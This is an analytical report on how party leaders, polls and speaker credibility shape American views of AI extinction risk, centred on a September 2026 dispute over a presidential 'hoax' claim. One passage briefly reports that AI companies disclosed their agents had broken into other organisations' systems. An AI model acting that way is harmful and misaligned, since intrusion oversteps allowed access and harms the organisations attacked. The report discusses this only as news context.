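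Pretreatment may also explain part of the difference, because by the time of the later study many Americans probably assumed that the parties were far apart on most issues, whether or not a survey mentioned it. But arguments still changed people's minds in that study, so a strong version of the earlier conclusion, that partisans in a polarised country hardly respond to reasons, looks wrong. The later study is also the better guide to what usually happens, because it covered 24 issues and the earlier one covered only two. It is still unclear whether a visible gap between the parties makes arguments somewhat less persuasive.

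These findings apply to people who have read the argument, since survey respondents had the message in front of them. A voter who receives one of Broockman and Butler's long letters may notice the line that states her legislator's position and skip the paragraphs on pension finance. Arguments may therefore persuade those who read them but still have little effect in ordinary life.

### Loyalty or a reasonable shortcut

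There are two common explanations for why people follow party cues. One is that they are loyal to their side and will adopt whatever it supports. The other is that they use the cue as a shortcut. Few voters have time to study pension plans, but a leader who shares their values and employs experts has probably looked into the matter. On this view, following that leader is no stranger than following a doctor's advice.

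The readings make different predictions about informed voters. Suppose a voter thinks that her party's leader judges policies correctly, by her own standards, three times out of four. If she has no idea whether a policy is good and he opposes it, she should lower her probability that it is good from 50% to 25%. If she has studied the policy and is 90% sure it is good, his opposition should lower that probability only to 75%, because odds of 9 to 1 fall to 3 to 1. If she is 98% sure, it should fall only to about 94%. A purely loyal voter would follow him in all three cases.

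In two large experiments reported in *Political Psychology*, Tappin and McKay found that giving people information about a policy weakened the influence of party cues, as the shortcut reading predicts, but getting them to think harder did not. This suggests that voters follow cues because they lack other information, not simply because they are lazy. A voter who knows nothing about a pension plan can think about it for an hour and still have little to go on except who supports it.

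This finding is in slight tension with the result that arguments and leader cues act independently. If a cue does not weaken an argument's effect, the argument should not weaken the cue's effect either, since both statements describe the same comparison. The results may differ because the two studies gave people different material. A description of what a policy does may let voters judge for themselves whether it suits them, so they hardly need their leader's opinion. A one-sided argument gives them one more consideration but leaves much of their uncertainty.

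Experiments on trade by Ma and Miles (2025), in *Uncertain Signals*, also provide evidence against blind loyalty. They told Americans which parties supported or opposed a hypothetical free trade agreement. When people's own party opposed the deal or the other party supported it, their support fell and they became more likely to look for more information about trade agreements, which someone who cared only about loyalty would have no need to do. Welcome cues, such as support from their own party, had little effect. Ma and Miles think the unwelcome cues made people anxious about who would lose from trade. The same cues had no significant effect on views about tax and youth employment.

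Barber and Pope's experiment is the best evidence that loyalty moves followers, because Republicans followed Trump towards policies that conservatives usually reject. But a Republican who knew little about the minimum wage and thought highly of Trump's judgement might sensibly have followed him in either direction. People who trust a leader's judgement also tend to feel loyal to him, so the finding that his admirers follow him most does not show which motive moves them. A better test would randomly tell some followers that the leader had not studied the issue, or stood to profit from his position. This should reduce his influence on followers who rely on his judgement, but not on those who act from loyalty.

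Together, the experiments are strong evidence that most partisans do not follow their leaders blindly, since arguments and information both affect them. But the experiments do not show that followers weigh a leader's word as carefully as the imaginary voter does. A person could favor her own side's position by a fixed amount and still respond to arguments exactly as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand observed.

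### When a cue about AI should be strong or weak

Party cues should be strongest on new issues that people know little about. Ma and Miles draw the same conclusion from earlier research, and add that people rely more on a cue when they trust its source. Their example is two trade agreements among the United States, Mexico and Canada. In 2017, 39% of Americans told pollsters that the older agreement, NAFTA, which Trump had attacked for years, had been bad for the country. In 2020, 80% expected its replacement to be good for the country, although the two agreements were remarkably similar and hardly anyone had read the new one's 930 pages. The comparison is only suggestive, because the polls asked different questions and this was not a randomised experiment.

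Much of AI policy is probably obscure to most voters. Few people have a settled view on whether frontier developers should submit their models to outside inspection before release, so Trump's statements on AI would probably move Republicans more than a new statement from him on abortion. Among Republicans who hear his statements on AI, those who know least about the subject would probably move most.

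A leader's cue should have less effect on followers who have personal experience of the issue. People who use a chatbot every day, or whose employer has replaced colleagues with one, have their own evidence about what AI does at work. Nobody has experienced human extinction, so a leader should find it easier to change followers' views about the danger of extinction than their views about jobs.

Unity within the party also matters. If a president dismisses the danger while senators from his own party demand safety rules, a loyal voter can side with either. Average opinion in the party should then move less, and followers may divide according to which politician they trust. When both parties are united on opposite sides, their voters should move apart, as they did on climate change in the United States. The trade experiments suggest that support from the opposing party can by itself put people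 off a policy, so a safety bill might lose Republican votes merely because prominent Democrats embraced it.

Polls taken before and after a leader speaks can test these predictions if they compare the parties. Suppose that worry about AI falls from 50% to 42% among Republicans after a Republican president plays down the danger, and from 52% to 50% among Democrats over the same weeks. Other news may have reassured everybody a little, so a first estimate of his effect on Republicans is 6 points, the difference between the two declines. That estimate could be wrong because Democrats may have reacted against him, which would widen the gap, or because other news may have affected the parties differently.

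If worry among Republicans did not change, it could be because few had heard the president, most had heard him and disagreed, or other Republican leaders had contradicted him. Pollsters can tell these explanations apart only if they also ask what people have heard and from whom. To learn about norms, they would also have to ask what respondents think other members of their party believe.

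## American party leaders on AI danger, and what voters said

For several years American parties gave voters few cues on AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) shows that parties in Europe and the United States gave AI and automation little space in their platforms and social media posts. By September 2026 the American president was calling the danger from AI a hoax, and some of his usual allies were publicly contradicting him.

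### Before the parties took sides

At first, state legislators of both parties mostly agreed about AI. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff report a survey of 129 state legislators from the winter of 2021–22. About two thirds thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called its social and ethical risks a major concern. They disagreed more about remedies. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal government regulation, but only 38% of Republicans did, while 53% of Republicans preferred looser oversight. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, so those who already cared about AI may be overrepresented. But *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) also found that local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 differed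 less by party over AI's likely effects than over whether government should regulate it.

Jacobson and colleagues also traced how four state laws passed. In Idaho in 2019, a Republican's bill required proof that software for assessing defendants before trial was free of bias, but some legislators denied that racial bias was a problem. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously after the sponsor dropped that requirement and kept only the one giving the public access to the software's workings. Colorado's 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing centred on discrimination and passed on a party-line vote. A year later, some of the same Republicans voted to restrict facial recognition after six academics testified in favour. Jacobson and colleagues conclude that AI divides the parties when a bill ties it to something they already fight about, such as race or the size of government.

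Battiston and colleagues tested how a politician's statements can influence people on an issue with so little party history. In October and early November 2024, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. A control group of 3,304 read no statement, and the others each read one of three statements by a fictional politician. The optimistic statement predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, the pessimistic one predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers, and the third balanced the two. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing, so almost all of them took in the message.

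In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The researchers also offered three Change.org petitions, and 45% of the control group said they would sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced that share by about 3 points, while the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. About two months later, the researchers resurveyed 2,991 respondents and found no remaining differences in policy views.

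The politician was invented and the statements came from no real party, so this did not test party cues. The statements were about jobs rather than extinction. The effects did not differ significantly between left and right, which is unsurprising if readers could not tell which side the politician was on.

The follow-up also included a question about what respondents thought other people believed, which AI surveys rarely cover. Respondents expected the balanced and pessimistic petitions to attract far more signatures than the optimistic one, and even those who had chosen the optimistic petition expected this. Battiston and colleagues think this explains why an optimistic statement did not make optimists more willing to sign. In late 2024, people who were hopeful about AI and jobs already seemed to think they were outnumbered. Nobody appears to have asked whether the same is true of extinction.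 If it is, worried people may need a famous ally less than the model of silent majorities suggests.

### How a partisan gap opened

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI's growing role in daily life made them more concerned than excited, but by June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI*. In a daily survey described in *Support for AI Development* (2024), Republicans' average support for developing AI further appears to overtake Democrats' in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election.

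Views about extinction changed most clearly among liberals. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives told YouGov that they were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. About three years later, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported figures of 61% and 44%. These figures fit several explanations. Republican leaders may have reassured conservatives just enough to offset alarming news, or the news may have had little effect on conservatives anyway. Liberals may have been responding to warnings about AI, or reacting against a president who had embraced the industry.

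Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies also diverged. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, but Anthropic's was only 1 point. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, according to The Washington Times (2026).

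If Republicans take their view of a company from the president, his hostility toward Anthropic could explain its small gap, since Republicans would not have given it the goodwill they gave its rivals. But the poll first included Anthropic in 2026, so its gap may have been just as small before the quarrel.

By then Trump had taken a side on regulation. After Republican leaders in Congress twice failed to block states from regulating AI, he signed an executive order in December 2025 that asked his advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, as Toscano and Stone (2026) recount in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The order also directed his administration to sue states that passed their own rules and to withhold funds from them. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) traces the party lines for the midterm elections to this order.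 Anyone who followed politics closely therefore had a good idea of the president's position months before he called the danger a hoax.

### The dispute of September 2026

By mid-September several AI companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a researcher leaving Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. Trump responded on Monday 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that he dismissed the warnings as part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. The same day he told a technology conference in Los Angeles by telephone that the robots would not take over.

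Trump gave reasons as well as insults. According to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, he asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, and predicted that AI and data centres would be the greatest engine of economic development in history. He also argued that slowing down would waste America's lead over China.

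David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had already blamed the warnings on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts now suggested that the alarm was a coordinated operation tied to the election and to competition from open-source AI. Vice President JD Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said that Americans shouldn't be scared of anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*. Large companies do sometimes welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, but a company can profit from a rule and still be right about the danger.

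Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, defended a narrower claim than the one in Trump's posts. He called the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years a hoax, and said a media storm 49 days before an election deserved suspicion. His claim is easier to defend, but it does not address the Anthropic researcher's warning, which put the chance of extinction within a decade at roughly 10%. Someone can be fairly confident of surviving and still consider a 10% risk intolerable.

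The argument about China is stronger. Even the Los Angeles Times column, which is hostile to Trump, concedes that it would be disastrous if the most powerful AI were built to favour authoritarian rule. Whether this justifies racing ahead depends on how soon AI could become uncontrollable, whether developers can prevent that while moving fast, and whether China would agree to slow down too. People who answer these questions differently can favour opposite policies while caring equally about American security and human survival.

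Some of the opposition to Trump's position came from his own movement. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump loyalist, spoke at the same Washington conference as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator who had earlier that month proposed banning the development of superintelligence. Sanders called for a pause because he thought it was too dangerous to continue without a plan. Bannon said people needed time to make the right decision, and objected to the idea that anyone who wants to slow down is helping China. He also told the audience not to trust anything AI "oligarchs" say. Trump distrusted the same executives, but he concluded that they were inventing the danger, while Bannon wanted others to keep them in check.

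More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Thom Tillis said the danger was real and not a hoax, and Senator John Kennedy worried that AI could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Senator Josh Hawley had already introduced a bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI systems. Republican voters who followed the news heard their party's politicians disagree, and in Zaller's account of public opinion this should make them less likely to follow the president's cue.

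Trump also made the issue more partisan by comparing it with older disputes. He listed the AI warnings alongside the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and likened them to what he called the Democrats' "Global Warming Scam". The comparison could lead his supporters to see warnings of extinction as a typical Democratic claim, and so divide voters over the risk as Colorado's legislators were divided over discrimination in insurance pricing.

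On 19 September Trump repeated the hoax claim but also promised an "AI Force" and an AI czar, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*. Ten days later, he and leaders of OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which he described as a way for the industry to "self-police". The Associated Press (September 2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, reported that the accord covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Republicans could take the accord as a sign that AI posed a danger, or as reassurance that the president had dealt with the danger and no law was necessary.

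### What voters told pollsters

In April, before the dispute, Fox News asked registered voters whether they had a favourable opinion of AI. 53% of Republicans did, as did 57% of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable opinion. The question measured general feeling about AI, which people might dislike because of jobs or privacy, so the answers are little evidence of their views on extinction.

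Public First, a British firm, polled 2,064 adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by respondents' 2024 presidential vote. Trump posted on the afternoon of 14 September, so some respondents answered before they could have seen his posts. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

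Two polls followed the accord. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post from 9 to 13 October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The University of Georgia telephoned 1,000 likely Georgia voters from 7 to 15 October for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026). The table also includes a March survey by Napolitan News Service (2026), whose question used the China argument to support one side.

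| Dates in 2026 | View | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–10 March | Light regulation of AI companies is a bigger risk than strict rules that might let China lead | 42% | 48% | Napolitan News Service |
| 13–15 September | AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | 72%* | 61%* | The Blaze |
| 13–15 September | Developers should pause to reduce the risks | 58%* | 44%* | The Blaze |
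| 24–28 September | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| 9–13 October | There is a high risk of human extinction from AI's growth | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |
| 9–13 October | The federal government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
| 7–15 October, Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |

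*Harris and Trump voters in 2024, not people who identify with each party.

Most Republicans still wanted the government to do more after a month in which the president had called the danger a hoax and then praised self-policing. His statements may have moved them somewhat toward his position, though, since support for regulation might have risen even higher if he had stayed silent.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and the partisan gap was also small on this question. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Republicans were more likely to give a high priority to competing with countries such as China. A Republican might therefore share a Democrat's goal of keeping AI under human control and still oppose slowing its development.

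### Why the polls cannot show a cue effect

The partisan gap on extinction risk was 11 points in mid-September, on a question that counted anyone who saw at least a moderate risk, and 16 points in October, on one that counted only those who saw a high risk. Because the thresholds differ, the wider gap is not good evidence that Trump's posts persuaded more Republicans that they were safe.

In the Politico poll, the gap between Trump and Harris voters depends on the threshold chosen. In both groups, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the totals to 34% of Trump voters and 43% of Harris voters, a gap of 9 points. Adding those who saw a moderate risk brings them to 61% and 72%, a gap of 11 points.

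The Napolitan question even reversed the gap. Respondents had to weigh the risks of light regulation against the possibility that strict rules would help China, and Republicans were more worried about light regulation than Democrats were. Perhaps the mention of China put off some Democrats, or the phrase about companies made Republicans think of Big Tech. A poll with this wording in March, followed by one with the Georgia wording in October, would have made it look as though a large partisan gap had suddenly appeared.

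To compare how far each party moved, pollsters would have to ask similar samples the same question before and after 14 September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) provides a possible baseline. The center asked members of each party the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026, including whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and could repeat them after the dispute.

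Even then they would detect only a large effect. The February–March round included 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans. With samples of that size before and after, and about half of each party agreeing, the margin of error on the change in the gap between the parties would be roughly 8 points. Trump might have changed the minds of 5% of Republicans, or millions of people, without the polls clearly showing it. Pollsters could detect smaller effects by questioning the same people twice, since differences between individuals would then add less noise.

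The ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos pollsters repeated a question about which party people trust to handle AI. In April Americans were roughly evenly split between the two parties. In October 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 49% neither. Trump's stance may have hurt his party, but the same pollsters found that his overall approval was at a record low that month, so Republicans may have lost trust on many issues at once. Trust in a party is also different from belief in the danger, since a voter might abandon the Republicans over data centres without thinking about extinction.

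One might instead compare Trump's most committed followers with other Republicans. In the October poll, 80% of MAGA Republicans approved of his handling of AI, against 49% of the rest. But people who think Trump handles things well are more likely to call themselves MAGA, and naming him in a question invites people to answer based on their feelings about him rather than their views on AI policy. About six in ten Republicans identify as MAGA, so roughly 68% of all Republicans approve. If 54% of Republicans also think the federal government does too little to regulate AI, at least a fifth of the party must hold both views, perhaps because they blame Congress for the lack of regulation.

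Pretreatment is another difficulty, because attentive Republicans could have adopted Trump's view after his December 2025 order. A survey from August 2026 is therefore not a true baseline for them, and the hoax posts may have repeated, in stronger language, a cue they had already received.

### Leaders may be following voters

Many Republicans wanted regulation before Republican senators contradicted Trump. The Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* describes a 2025 survey in which 53% of Republicans and 60% of Democrats believed AI would threaten humanity's future. The parties hardly differed on whether government should regulate it strictly. *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in May 2026 that Republican voters generally did not accept that having no regulation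 was best.

Politicians also pay attention to public opinion on AI. Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's position the least popular in America, a comment on voters' views rather than on the danger. Barack Obama wanted Democrats to emphasise AI regulation in the midterm campaign, according to Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026). The essay, written from a conservative perspective, defends Trump's refusal to follow opinion and compares the alarm to past panics. It quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman, who held that a representative owes voters his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. Burke's view is a reasonable guide for leaders when the public is wrong, but the essay gives little reason to think the public is wrong about extinction.

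Trump's September posts do not look like an attempt to follow voters, since many in his own party disagreed. His promise of an AI czar and the accord that followed look more like concessions to public concern, though he may have planned them for other reasons. He also misjudged or misdescribed who opposed data centres when he blamed the "Radical Left". Stan cites a New York Times and Siena College survey from that month in which 47% of Republican likely voters opposed building them.

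Voters can also divide over AI without hearing from their leaders about it. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes findings that people's views on AI policy already match their broader politics. A Democrat who wants the government to regulate banks and factories may well want it to regulate AI, whatever Trump says. Leaders' statements therefore aren't needed to explain the partisan gap on remedies, which existed among legislators years earlier. The gap on extinction is a better place to look for leaders' influence, because liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 and neither party's traditional programme implies a view on how likely AI is to kill everyone.

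### The experiment still missing

Random assignment could distinguish between leaders shaping voters' views and leaders following them, but no published experiment appears to have randomly told some Americans where a real party leader stands on AI danger and compared their views with those of people who weren't told. The closest studies each lack part of this design. In May 2026, the advocacy group ARI told 750 Republican voters that Trump was considering a plan to test advanced AI for national security risks before release, and asked whether they supported it. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) reports that 77% did. The poll had no comparison group that read about the plan without any mention of Trump, so it can't show how much of the support was due to his name.

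Toscano and Stone did the reverse, showing voters real quotations about AI without the speakers' names. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo XIV that AI's builders must cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 35% with Sacks that the country should clear away red tape to help its companies win. The differences reflect what the speakers said, and perhaps how well they said it. If a random half of the sample had also seen the names, Toscano and Stone could have measured how much seeing Sacks's name raised Republicans' agreement with him.

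Other researchers have randomised party or identity without testing the effect of a leader's position. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) tested reactions to a party's misconduct rather than to its opinion. Some participants learned that either the Republican or the Democratic Party had used AI deceptively. The planned outcomes included whether participants saw this as breaking a norm and whether they supported a moratorium on AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a registered experiment due to run until 1 November 2026, asks participants to reflect on different aspects of their identity before they divide $100 among organisations that deal with different effects of AI.

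Politico and Public First have already used a more suitable design in a poll on taxes. In December 2025 they randomly varied who endorsed a bill. The median Trump supporter would accept about $65 a month in extra taxes for a bill that Trump backed, according to Particle.news' *New Poll Shows Trump Endorsement Drives Supporters to Accept Higher Taxes*. On some measures his endorsement had more than twice the effect of those from other Republican lawmakers. If the same held for AI, Tillis and Kennedy would only partly offset the president's influence on Republicans who had heard all three. But most people know much less about how AI might escape control than about what a tax bill would cost them, so Trump could sway them more on AI than on taxes.

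A similar experiment on AI could show one group of Republicans Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, a second group Tillis's reply, a third both statements, and a control group neither. Researchers would ask participants how likely they think extinction is and whether developers should pause. They would also need to ask how many other Republicans take the danger seriously, and whether participants would voice concern in front of other Republicans. If Trump's claim changed only the answers to the last two questions, he could make concern about extinction harder to voice within his party without persuading anyone that it was unfounded.

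## Whether the speaker's expertise, fame and interests matter

When Trump dismissed warnings from AI companies, his argument was partly about who was giving them. A listener may react differently to the same warning that AI could kill everyone depending on whether it comes from a chief executive, a university scientist, an actor or a senator from her own party. All four have status, but status covers several properties. Expertise is knowledge of the subject, and trustworthiness is readiness to report it honestly. Fame is how many people recognise the speaker, and shared identity is membership of a group the listener also belongs to, such as a political party. The head of an AI company may be expert and famous yet widely distrusted, while an engineer who has just resigned from it may be just as expert and more trusted, but unknown.

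### The same article under different names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four controversies of the day and varied the source named at the end. One article discussed whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, and others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In an earlier questionnaire, 94% of the class had called Oppenheimer trustworthy, and 1% had called *Pravda* trustworthy.

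Across the four topics, the share of students who moved towards an article's conclusion exceeded the share who moved away by 23 percentage points under a trusted name and 7 points under a distrusted one. The students learned the facts about equally well from both, answering 84% and 82% of the quiz questions correctly. In Zaller's terms, the name affected whether they accepted the message but not whether they received it.

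Four weeks later the difference had gone, with net change down to about 12% for the trusted sources and up to about 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that people remember an argument longer than they remember to discount it. A warning that someone dismisses as corporate marketing could therefore still influence them a month later. The researchers expected an exception when a speaker is so closely tied to a position that the issue brings him to mind, which may be true of Elon Musk and AI danger.

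The main results come from only 61 students. No group read the articles without a named source, so the experiment cannot show whether Oppenheimer's name made them more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made them less so. It also doesn't separate expertise from honesty, since Oppenheimer presumably had the advantage in both. Readers of the article on the future of cinemas may have judged the two separately. A film-gossip columnist persuaded slightly more of them than the business magazine *Fortune*, although 21% of students called her trustworthy, compared with 89% for *Fortune*. Perhaps they thought she knew the film business, but with only about 30 readers for each name, the difference could also be chance.

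### What fame adds

Fame is hard to separate from expertise when the speaker is famous for the subject being discussed. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes an experiment in which more people changed their opinion when a contrary evaluation supposedly came from the poet T. S. Eliot than when it supposedly came from a fellow student. Eliot was both a celebrity and an authority on literature.

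Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement for an ordinary product, with strong or weak arguments and endorsements from sports stars or average citizens. The endorser mattered more to students who had little stake in the product, and the quality of the arguments mattered more to those who had a larger one. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, found something similar for likability. Students who expected to discuss a topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and whether they liked the speaker made no difference.

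A film star's warning about AI should therefore be most persuasive to people who think the subject hardly concerns them. If more people come to think AI affects their lives, a speaker's arguments should influence them more than they do now, and fame should matter less.

Famous people also reach larger audiences, and a message may spread for that reason alone. Alatas and colleagues separated reach from celebrity endorsement in a Twitter experiment that promoted vaccination in Indonesia. Celebrities let the researchers use their accounts to post some messages as the celebrity's own and to retweet others written by ordinary users. When a follower retweeted a message, the next readers saw who had written it, but not that a celebrity had retweeted it. They therefore saw the celebrity's name only if the celebrity was the author, although the message reached them through a celebrity's follower in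 both cases. They were more likely to like or retweet the message when they could see the name.

The Indonesian result is better evidence of what people will repeat in front of others than of what they privately believe, because passing on a message is a public act. The evidence that the campaign changed beliefs about vaccination was weaker. Vaccination also has official medical backing, and people may be less willing to repeat an actor's claim about human extinction if they think their friends will laugh at it.

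### Why an executive's warning is ambiguous

A speaker's credibility also depends on what they stand to gain. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) found that even someone of low standing can persuade people by arguing against their own interest. Rozenberg Quarterly gives the example of a criminal who called for stronger law enforcement. Listeners know that a criminal would benefit from weaker courts, so one who asks for tougher ones probably means it.

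An AI executive's interest is harder to identify than a criminal's. Warning that a product could kill everyone may frighten customers and invite regulation, but it may also advertise the product's power. Listeners who think mainly of the harm to the company should find the warning more convincing than those who think mainly of the publicity.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference can matter. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high. She believes that an executive would warn the public 50% of the time if the risk were high, and 10% of the time if it were low. By Bayes' rule, the probability she should assign to high risk after hearing a warning is

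(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.10 / 0.18 ≈ 56%

Now suppose she believes that executives would warn 40% of the time even if the risk were low, because warnings also advertise the product. The 0.1 becomes 0.4, and her probability rises only to 0.10 / 0.42, or about 24%. The table adds a speaker who rarely gives warnings because they do so much harm to his own interests.

| How the listener sees the speaker | Warns if risk is high | Warns if risk is low | Her probability of high risk after a warning | After silence |
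|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns mainly when there is danger | 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| Also warns to advertise | 50% | 40% | 24% | 17% |
| Loses heavily by warning | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |

The listener raises her estimate of the risk most when the warning comes from the speaker who stands to lose by giving it, even though he is the least likely of the three to warn when the risk is high. The size of the increase depends on how much more likely a speaker is to warn when the risk is high than when it is low. That ratio is 15 to 1 for him, compared with 5 to 1 and 1.25 to 1 for the other two.

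Most listeners probably don't know which kind of executive they are hearing, so a warning can make them both more worried about AI and more suspicious of the speaker. If a listener thinks the first two descriptions are equally likely, a warning raises her probability of high risk from 20% to 33%. It also raises her probability that the executive is the advertising kind from 50% to 70%, because that kind warns more often. Similar warnings from other companies would add little evidence if their executives share the same motive to advertise.

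### Sincerity, marketing and regulation

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists the commercial motives that critics have suggested for talk of extinction. Such talk makes the technology sound powerful, which is good publicity and attracts investors. It also gives executives influence over regulators, who may conclude that only the companies understand the danger. A company can also call for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding both rules on the products it already sells and awkward questions about copyright and surveillance.

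The best evidence for the regulatory motive is companies' response to a proposed binding law. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers, although OpenAI's leaders had publicly called for regulation. Their opposition suggests that the companies wanted influence over future rules more than strict rules soon. But a company can believe in the danger and still oppose a particular bill because it thinks the bill is badly drafted.

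The argument that warnings about AI risk are marketing draws on a change in tone by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Early in 2015 he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and by late 2023 he said he did not think everyone would go extinct. To a critic, he seems to have used fear to attract money and talent to a new laboratory, then dropped it when it began to attract regulators. But he may have changed his mind, and he made the first statement before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI product of his own to advertise.

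*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the accusation against Musk by noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone accused him. The gift is some evidence that he was worried at the time, but he could have had the alleged motive before anyone accused him of it. $10 million is also a small sum for Musk, and giving it could have earned him goodwill.

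If warnings of extinction helped sell AI, the heads of Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft would have had good reason to issue them too. Yet in the first years after ChatGPT's release, they mostly played down the danger or said nothing about extinction. Perhaps only young laboratories needed the attention. But scientists with no product to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, have given much the same warning, so the idea did not depend on marketing.

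Critics also have to show that extinction talk has the effects they attribute to it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether such talk causes investment in AI or explains why executives dominate the policy debate. Companies in many industries ask to regulate themselves without claiming that their products could end the world. Even if a warning benefits a company, that does not show why its leader gave it.

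The record best fits founders who worried about AI early on and later adjusted their statements to suit their companies. But even if they were proven sincere, listeners still wouldn't know how much to learn from a warning. A founder who started his company because he feared AI may keep warning whatever the evidence shows, so listeners learn little from his warnings. They would learn more from a cynic who, to protect himself from later blame, speaks up only when his engineers have found something alarming.

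Few ordinary people seem to have dismissed warnings of AI extinction risk as marketing in 2023. For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked Americans who rejected that year's one-sentence statement on extinction to explain why. About 36% said other problems mattered more, 23% said AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said it was not yet a threat. Distrust of the signatories' motives was not a common theme. But the statement's text named no executives, so respondents had little reason to think about them.

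### Scientist or news article

One experiment varied both what people read about AI and the source the text cited. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, surveyed 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental effects. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity in a year as Ireland. Each text cited either scientific research or a news article. A control group read nothing.

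Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5, and the table shows how much each text changed ratings from that average, adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Text | Scientific source | News source |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

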